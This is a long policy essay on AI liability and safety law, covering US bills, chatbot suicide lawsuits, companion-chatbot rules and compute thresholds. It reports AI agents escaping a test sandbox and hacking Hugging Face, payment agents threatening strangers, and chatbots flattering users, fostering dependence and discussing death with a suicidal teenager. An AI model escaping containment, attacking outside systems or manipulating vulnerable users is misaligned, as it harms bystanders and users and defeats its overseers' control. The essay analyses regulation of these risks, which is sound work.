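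The bill did not define "non-user", so it would have been unclear whether the term covered people like Laura Mack, the tenant who unknowingly negotiated with an AI agent. The Hugging Face attack shows another problem. OpenAI's own staff were presumably the users in that test, and if they could have anticipated the attack, the second condition would fail and strict liability would not apply. A developer that foresaw the danger would then be better off under the bill than one that didn't, although Hugging Face could still sue it for negligence. Lawmakers could fix this by not counting the developer's own staff as users.

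H5224 closely follows the work of Gabriel Weil, an American law professor. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil treats AI risk mainly as an externality and argues for strict liability and compulsory insurance. He also proposes punitive damages for small accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but no developer could pay $1 trillion. Suppose also a 1 in 10 chance that the same flaw first causes a small accident. If courts add $1 billion in damages for that accident, the developer expects to pay $100 million and has a reason to fix the flaw. However, a court would need a credible estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

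The General Assembly sent H5224 to the House Judiciary Committee, and it did not become law.

### Proposals in Congress

The proposals that followed the Hugging Face attack share some of the Rhode Island bill's concerns. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September 2026. Roll Call reports that it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who deploy agents to commit crimes. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse described only plans to introduce it.

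Victims of hacking are nearly always outsiders, so the Hawley-Murphy bill would mainly help bystanders. But recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A hospital whose systems an agent had disabled would therefore have a harder case to prove under this part of the bill than a pedestrian suing a carmaker under Elmore. The criminal penalties may matter more, because executives could go to prison, whereas a company can treat damages as a business expense.

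Hacking laws usually require proof of intent, as the law professor Paul Ohm told the senators. He recommended letting victims sue both developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. He also proposed strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths connected to an AI cyberattack, according to LaCasse. Rhode Island's presumption about a model's state of mind was another way to address the difficulty of proving intent.

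Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the beneficiaries more broadly as "those harmed" by AI systems, which could include users. The law would favour bystanders over users only if the first description is the correct one.

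The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Rhode Island bill. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs justified the legislation partly by pointing to models that had hacked other companies.

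The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, internally or externally. Internal deployment matters here because that is where the Hugging Face attack began. However, the testing duties apply to frontier models in general, and only the liability rule singles out third parties. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, as Hashim and colleagues note, and Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer.

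Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents show who must pay for what an agent does. A hacked company with good lawyers might still win under existing law, but the case would take years.

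H5224 and the SAFE draft both concentrate on models that act in ways nobody intended. This leaves out the girls in Almendralejo, because the users intended the harm. Malicious use also topped Li and colleagues' list of causes, so a law limited to unintended actions would miss much of the harm that bystanders have suffered.

### Open-weight models

A developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the numbers that make the model work, so other people can run and modify it on their own computers. The developer can't monitor these copies or recall them if it finds a flaw. Under H5224, the developer would still have been liable for many of them. Critics can call this unfair because other people control how the copies run.

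The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, suggests a compromise. Its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would keep the developer of an AI system liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version of it for five years after release. The bill covers events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, do $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. It does not distinguish users from bystanders and would do nothing for people harmed in smaller events.

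Shavell's argument is weaker when the product is free. A carmaker can raise its price to cover the harm its cars do, but the developer of a free model has no price to raise. Most of the model's benefit goes to researchers, small businesses and other users, so a developer that has to pay for all the harm may withhold a model whose benefits exceed its harms. The European Union's liability directive avoids this by exempting non-commercial open-source software, but the exemption leaves victims without a claim against the developer.

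A developer that can't recall a model has a stronger reason to test it before release. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that Congress adjust duties according to whether a harm "can be contained and remedied", and require safeguards that users can't easily remove. This approach seems better than unlimited liability, because a small developer can plan for a test but not for every later use of its model. The safeguard requirement would still be hard to apply to image models, since no one has shown how to make a safeguard that survives determined fine-tuning.

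### Companies that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $50,000. Even under strict liability, it has no financial reason to spend $200,000 to remove a risk that costs other people five times as much.

The largest developers can pay a great deal, but they can also use contracts to pass the cost to smaller businesses. The Future of Life Institute proposes voiding contracts that require others to cover a frontier developer's liability. Its proposed strict liability rule would not cover operators or users, although victims could still sue them under existing law. H5224 would not have stopped a developer from recovering its losses from a letting agency by contract. A foreign developer with no assets in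 the United States could ignore a judgment.

This objection favors imposing duties in advance over relying on lawsuits. A regulator can make a small company test its agent before connecting it to other people's systems, regardless of how much the company could pay in damages afterwards. The same testing can protect users, so the problem doesn't by itself justify stricter protection for bystanders. But bystanders, unlike large customers, can't check a supplier's finances or demand proof of insurance.

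### Does insurance help?

Governments could require AI companies to insure against harm to third parties, as they do with drivers. In the example above, an insurer that knew the risk and covered the full $1 billion would charge about $1 million plus its costs. It would charge much less if the company removed the danger, which would give the company a good reason to spend the $200,000.

Evidence from car insurance is mixed. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, 2004) used data from American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that laws reducing drivers' liability for accidents raised traffic deaths by about 6%. This supports the idea that liability makes people more careful. But the study also found that getting more drivers insured led to more deaths, presumably because insured drivers had less to lose. Insurance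 can therefore help victims collect compensation but also increase the number of victims, unless insurers notice carelessness and charge for it.

Insurers will find it harder to notice carelessness with AI. Car insurers have millions of past accidents to learn from, while an AI developer may replace its model before an insurer has a year's data on it. A single flaw can also affect every customer at once, so an insurer can't count on low claims in one place to offset high claims in another. Some insurers have responded by avoiding the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business cover.

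Nuclear liability law is another model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site, and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, which no single insurer would have offered. Each owner also has a reason to care about the others' safety, since it may have to pay for their accidents. But the law limits the industry's liability to that amount, so if the damage is greater, the neighbours depend on Congress choosing to pay the rest.

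## The case for protecting users at least as strongly

Rhode Island's bill would have given users no protection, however badly a model hurt them. Parents who have lost children after long conversations with chatbots, and the lawyers and senators who support them, want the law to protect users at least as well as bystanders. On this view, an injury counts the same whoever suffers it. Users also have far more contact with a system than anyone else, and many of them are children or people in distress. A law that ranked them below bystanders would give the least protection to the people with the most contact.

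The Pew Research Center found in late 2025 that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. In October of that year, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so the estimate indicates how many vulnerable people use the product but not how many it harms.

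Senator Josh Hawley says parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and he sees no reason to treat AI chatbots differently (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). He also backs the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would mainly help bystanders, so people who want strong protection for users don't necessarily want less for anyone else.

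### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk with chatbots that play characters, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long and intimate conversations with some of these chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October, alleging that the app's design had caused his death.

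Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Garcia was really complaining about speech, and that courts had rejected similar suits over music, films and video games. George Mason University (2026) also quotes its argument that product liability law does not apply to services or intangible ideas.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech, as Harrison Dupré also reports in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*. On the second argument, she ruled that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it, a ruling quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

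Conway's distinction works well for some features. An app that never checks its users' ages has the same flaw whatever its chatbots talk about. The distinction is harder to apply to flattery, which a company can train into a chatbot but which users encounter only as words. A later court could classify a flattering chatbot either way.

No jury ruled on the distinction in this case. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle with several other families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

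Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put itself up for sale (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, so families with new claims would have to join its other creditors. Like bystanders, users can therefore end up with claims against a company that owes more than it has.

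### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach", in the words of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In their *First Amended Complaint*, they accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

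OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent.

The hundred referrals are evidence that a safeguard existed, and perhaps that no chatbot could have prevented the death. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, yet the conversation continued. Whether that made the design defective depends on what else ChatGPT told him and on what a safer design would have done.

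In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped Raine with eleven other cases, over the objection of Adam's parents. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve until a judge took charge of them. The petition behind the order blames these design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that imitate human empathy, flattery, and constant availability. Users may well enjoy all of these, so a company competing for customers has little reason to remove them.

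The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the eight cases that the petition discusses. Three of the people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, and the other two were 16 and 17. The twelve cases also include a suit over the death of a bystander, a woman whose son killed her after conversations with ChatGPT. A bank brought that suit as her executor.

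Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated cases by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April. He had started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions. His father alleges that the chatbot later acted as a philosophy mentor and did not end the conversation when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

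A central question in all these cases is still whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Conway's ruling doesn't bind a California court. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families lose their strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence. A judge in Los Angeles took this approach to social media platforms, ruling that they were not products but letting negligence claims against them go ahead.

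In states that follow Elmore, a ruling that a chatbot is a product would help an injured bystander as much as an injured user. If it were ruled a service, both would have to prove carelessness.

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. This charge does not depend on whether OpenAI sells a product or a service, because a company can mislead customers about either. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. The suits mention the attack on Hugging Face too, and Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

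### SB 243 and rules for minors

Lawsuits come after an injury, but California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on operators of *companion chatbots* before anyone is hurt. Such chatbots are AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, as well as most video game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

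If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not. The chatbot may not talk with anybody unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to a crisis service. The operator must publish this protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how often it made such referrals.

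Operators have additional duties to users they know are minors. They must tell these users that they are talking to an AI system, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator broke these rules may sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual damage, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The fixed sum makes small claims more worthwhile. A parent could also sue, as in principle could a stranger, although the operator's duties cover only what happens between the chatbot and its user.

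The extra duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that avoids asking may avoid the duties. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, instead requires the same reminders for users of every age. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify every user's age and would ban AI companions for minors.

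| Measure | What every user gets | What minors get in addition |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Notice if the chatbot could pass for human; suicide protocol | Break reminders; limits on sexual content |
| New York's companion law | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Nothing |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Age check; notice every 30 minutes | A ban on AI companions |
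| AI LEAD Act, as introduced | A right to sue; no liability waivers | Courts presume that a risk was not obvious |

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California bill. AB 1064 would have barred children's access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this could amount to a total ban for minors, since hardly any company can promise that a chatbot will never do a particular thing. Character.AI voluntarily went almost that far in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

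### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. It would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States, but only for lawsuits filed after it became law, so it would not settle the dispute in the San Francisco cases. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) gives an injured person four grounds for a claim against a developer:

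- The developer took too little care over the design.
- The developer took too little care over instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express warranty, a specific promise the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The fourth ground is strict liability. A victim who claims that a product's design was defective must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Because foreseeable misuse counts and teenagers predictably ignore age limits, a developer would find it harder to defend itself by pointing out that a teenager had ignored one.

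The bill would also stop developers and operators from using terms and conditions to waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. The same ban would cover developers' contracts with operators. Users who accept the terms would therefore keep their legal claims, unlike space passengers, who sign a waiver.

The bill's main provision for minors concerns warnings. A developer need not warn about a risk that is open and obvious to the user, but under the bill courts would presume that no risk is obvious to a user under 18, which the developer could try to rebut. The bill does not require age checks or limit what a chatbot may discuss with a child.

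The bill covers bystanders on the same four grounds as users, because its operative text lets "any person" bring a claim and requires no contract with the developer. Its sponsors nevertheless presented it as a law for customers. Hawley spoke of parents "and any consumer", and the section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

Bystanders might even do better under the bill than under some laws written with them in mind. According to Lanphear, a lawyer who writes from the defence side, "harm" in the bill includes financial and reputational injury. The woman who paid a stranger's rent out of fright could therefore claim her money from the developer if she proved a defect or carelessness. She could not claim it under the European directive, and might not have been able to under Rhode Island's bill.

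The bill does treat users differently, but only on warnings. Courts would judge a warning by what an ordinary user knows, and would excuse a developer if the risk was obvious to the user. This rule repeats the mistake Justice Mosk corrected in Pike, where the buyer's knowledge of a blind spot did not protect the man standing in it. A bystander could still bring a design claim, which has no such exception.

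Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written, and criticises its definition of harm for including the "distortion of a person's behavior". She asks how anyone would prove that. The phrase seems to fit chatbots that foster dependence, but advertising and novels change people's behaviour too. The bill requires the distortion to be highly offensive to a reasonable person, which narrows the definition but doesn't make it much clearer.

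### Adults who want the chatbot as it is

Protecting users can mean overruling their choices. A landlord loses nothing he was entitled to if a law stops his payment agent from threatening strangers. But a law that stops a chatbot from discussing death, or from playing a devoted partner, takes away conversations that adults chose to have and whose risks fall mainly on them. Character.AI argued similarly in Garcia that lawsuits like it would restrict the public's right to receive speech.

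The Habib complaint objects that ChatGPT romanticised death by describing how ancient figures such as Seneca had died. A student writing an essay on Stoicism may need much the same information, and a chatbot that refuses to give it is a worse tutor. But the same passage could be dangerous for a boy who has just asked whether he should kill himself.

Defenders of strong user duties can reply that the duties need not be the same for everyone. A company's chatbot could discuss Seneca freely with most adults, apply tighter settings to children, and respond differently to anyone who shows signs of suicidal thinking. SB 243 already works partly this way. The objection is strongest against uniform restrictions and much weaker against a reminder every three hours or a ban on liability waivers, because neither stops an adult from doing anything.

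Age is the easiest of these differences to write into law, but it only roughly indicates vulnerability. An age limit of 18 would have covered two of the five people whose deaths Volokh lists. Age checks also reduce adults' privacy somewhat, since a company can't identify children without checking everyone's age.

Distress is a better guide, but it changes over time. Mathias Habib used ChatGPT for years before he mentioned suicide, so a questionnaire at sign-up would not have identified him. The company would have to notice the change during the conversation, which is easier if it remembers earlier ones. But parents object to that kind of memory. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) criticised chatbots for building "a psychiatric profile of our kids". A law could allow companies to use such information for safety but not to keep people talking, though a regulator would have trouble checking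 that they complied.

### Equal injuries, unequal duties

Rules that set stricter duties toward children and people in distress depend on who bears the risk. A 15-year-old and a 40-year-old may use the same model for the same purpose, so tiers based on capability or application would not distinguish them. The duties differ because the child is less likely to understand the risk, can't consent to it in the same way and may find it harder to stop, which are all parts of the exposure pattern. Radiation rules similarly set a lower dose limit for a pregnant worker's fetus than for the worker herself.

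This is consistent with counting every injury the same. Suppose a rule ending each companion chat after an hour would cost every user $2 a month in lost enjoyment, and would prevent $1 of harm to an average adult and $10 to an average child. If one user in ten is a child, the rule prevents an average of $1.90 of harm per user, slightly less than it costs. A regulator who had to treat all users alike would reject it, and children would go without a protection worth five times its cost. A regulator who could treat the two groups separately would apply the rule only to children. A dollar of harm counts the same for both groups, and the duties differ only because the safeguard prevents more harm to children than to adults.

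The same reasoning can justify stricter duties toward bystanders where they are less able than users to protect themselves. Someone who accepts it for children can't object on principle when a regulator applies it to strangers. The case for users then supports only a narrower claim, that merely being a user is a poor reason for less protection. An adult who understands a payment agent and can switch it off may need less protection than the stranger it threatens. But a lonely 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night may need more than almost any bystander, and a law that sorted people only into users and non-users would put him in the same class as that adult.

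## The case for sorting by capability or by application

Most AI safety laws are based on what a model can do or what it is used for, rather than on whether it endangers users or bystanders. California and the European Union impose duties on the developers of the most powerful models, regardless of whom those models might hurt, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. Other laws, including another part of the EU's, apply to anyone who uses AI for certain purposes, such as hiring or lending. Defenders of these approaches argue that a regulator can find out what a model can do, or what a system is for, long before anyone can say who will be in danger. They don't deny that it matters who gets hurt.

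### Testing a model before anyone uses it

A developer can test a model's abilities before releasing it. It can, for example, give the model the code of a web browser and count the security flaws it finds, without knowing who will use the model or why. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes the announcement as a sign of how fast such abilities are growing. That model's exposure pattern would include almost everybody who owns a computer, so the test result is a better guide to what the developer should do.

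A catastrophe can also reach every group at once. If a model helps someone make a contagious pathogen, the disease could infect the developer's staff, its customers and people who have never used a computer. Car regulators can protect occupants and pedestrians separately because the two groups are in different places when a crash happens, but no group is reliably out of reach of an epidemic.

A model can cause harm even before it has customers. One of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

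If an official had asked OpenAI before the test who was exposed, the company might honestly have answered "nobody", because the agents were supposed to stay in the sandbox. Outsiders were in danger only because the models could break out. Even if an exposure rule applied whenever agents might get out, somebody would have to measure their abilities first. A law for frontier models therefore needs a capability test even if its only aim is to protect outsiders.

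### How lawsuits can discourage testing

Duties imposed in advance would matter less if the fear of lawsuits made developers test their models anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks *tort law*, the law of compensation for injuries, can provide some of that pressure. He prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because negligence takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. If researchers use a model to find a new medicine, for example, the developer can't charge the future patients. Strict liability could therefore discourage useful models even when developers charge for them, which is a serious objection to bills like Rhode Island's.

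He would also make negligence law more generous to victims, whether or not they were users. Courts would compensate economic and emotional injuries when a model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong. If a model did something close to a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, a victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

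However, Ramakrishnan argues that no reform of liability law would be enough, because lawsuits give developers a reason not to look for danger. A test that reveals a flaw can become evidence against the company.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a flaw that would do $100 million of harm. If it doesn't test for the flaw, victims could prove their case only three times in ten, so it expects to pay $3 million. If it tests and finds the flaw, it can spend $20 million to halve the harm to $50 million. But victims who obtain the test report would win nine times in ten, so the developer would also expect to pay them $45 million. Its expected cost if it tests is therefore 10% of $65 million, or $6.5 million. Testing would cut the total expected cost to everyone from $10 million to $7 million, but the developer expects to be $3.5 million better off if it doesn't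 test.

This problem is worst for frontier models, because hardly anyone except the developer can discover the risks. Ramakrishnan therefore calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to ensure that developers properly investigate and reduce the risks. His argument supports testing duties well, but it doesn't show that capability should trigger them. The developer of a small voice-cloning model has much the same reason not to ask how often people use it for fraud.

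### Counting operations

"Dangerous abilities" are hard to define in a statute, so most frontier laws use *training compute* instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵, operations. A developer knows this figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

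| Law or bill | Training compute | Company size that triggers heavier duties | Gravest harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵, which the developer can contest | None | "Systemic risk" to health, safety, rights or society |
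| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Over 10²⁶ | Two levels, based on revenue and AI spending | Much the same as California's |

The model in the example would fall just below the American threshold, but it would exceed the European one ninefold.

SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and add safeguards before release, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Any developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish a report when it does so. The largest developers must also publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk.

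California lets companies design their own safeguards while the state collects evidence and checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. New York's law follows California's closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

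The size thresholds are partly the result of bargaining. In September 2025, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments to answer opponents had raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small firms paperwork, but it reflects what a company can afford, not what its model can do.

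The EU's version is more flexible. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the compute figure suggests, and the European Commission can add a smaller model to the class. When it decides whether to add one, the Commission may consider how widely people use the model, and it presumes a large reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. The capability rule therefore takes some account of exposure, but it is based on the number of customers rather than the number of people those customers might harm. The 200 business customers of a voice-cloning tool could use it to imitate millions of other people.

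### Fifty victims of any kind

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model contributes to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The risk must also be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (100 in an earlier draft) or of damage to more than $1 billion of property.

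The definition applies regardless of who the victims are. If a model hacks a chemical plant and causes an explosion, 51 dead employees count the same as 51 dead neighbours, even if the employees' own company was running the model. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. It excludes falls in the value of shares, so a drop in the developer's own share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion, but it otherwise treats insiders and outsiders alike.

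Defenders can reasonably reply that 51 deaths are a disaster whoever dies. But the definition also excludes many deaths and losses because they don't happen together. California's law and the July text require the harm to come from a "single incident", so if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, those deaths would not count. Most of them would not fit any of the three causes either. If payment agents wrongly collected $900 from each of many strangers, more than 1.1 million people would have to pay before the losses passed $1 billion, and each demand would probably still be a separate incident. The June draft of the federal bill left out the single-incident requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the sponsors restored it within weeks.

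The July text also sets a standard for how much risk is acceptable. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring its customers $5 billion in benefits, and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $200 billion of harm to people who have never used it. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the model passes. Most cost-benefit tests work this way, but the answers to Hermansson and Hansson's questions about who benefits and who bears the risk would not affect the result.

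Some supporters defend the focus on large disasters directly. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes voluntary checks for "everyday but serious risks", including chatbots that might steer a teenager toward self-harm, and argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for checks to be optional. The parents suing OpenAI would probably not describe their losses as "everyday", and the severity of catastrophic risks, though a good reason to make those checks compulsory, does not justify leaving the others voluntary.

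### FRONTIER, MONITOR and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. One supporter praised it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" that matter most, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties:

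- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and disclose serious safety incidents.
- Developers that also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development within three years would publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to give a government-licensed verification organisation continuous access to their models and records.

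If a verification organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days after a full one. These orders could also cover development and internal use, so the government could act before a model had customers.

*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an article on LessWrong, calls FRONTIER "a visibility bill at heart", though one with "a big stick attached". FRONTIER would require developers to disclose more than California's SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model must report this as a critical incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. The July text of FRONTIER would require a report even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so that part of SB 53 would not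 have required a report.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The July text would have overridden state laws on frontier safety, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues report that it also sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). It would go further by requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The White House has separately told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

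Anthropic had circulated a draft bill of its own, which *Politico* published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER. Outside evaluators, who could certify themselves, would assess the models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Like FRONTIER at the time, the draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

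Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would not defer to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft therefore distinguishes between insiders and outsiders only as people whom a block might harm.

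There is a fair case for involving a judge, since an official could otherwise shut down a company's product for political reasons, and Hashim notes that the executive branch has already targeted Anthropic. A list that includes only the downsides of acting is harder to defend. Hashim also says the draft's rules on security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

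### Small models and distant thresholds

Supporters of exposure tiers object most strongly to the compute threshold. Voice-cloning models and the models behind sexual deepfakes take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and no plausible threshold would include either kind without also including thousands of harmless models.

The threshold also becomes less accurate with time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, partly by training small models on the answers of large ones. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations one year may need a fraction of that a few years later, so an equally dangerous successor could fall outside the law. The July text of FRONTIER requires the regulator to review the threshold every two years in light of such advances, but allows it only to raise the number. Raising it spares developers whose models have become ordinary by current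 standards, but does not cover a small model that has acquired a dangerous skill. The EU handles this problem better because it has the power to add smaller models.

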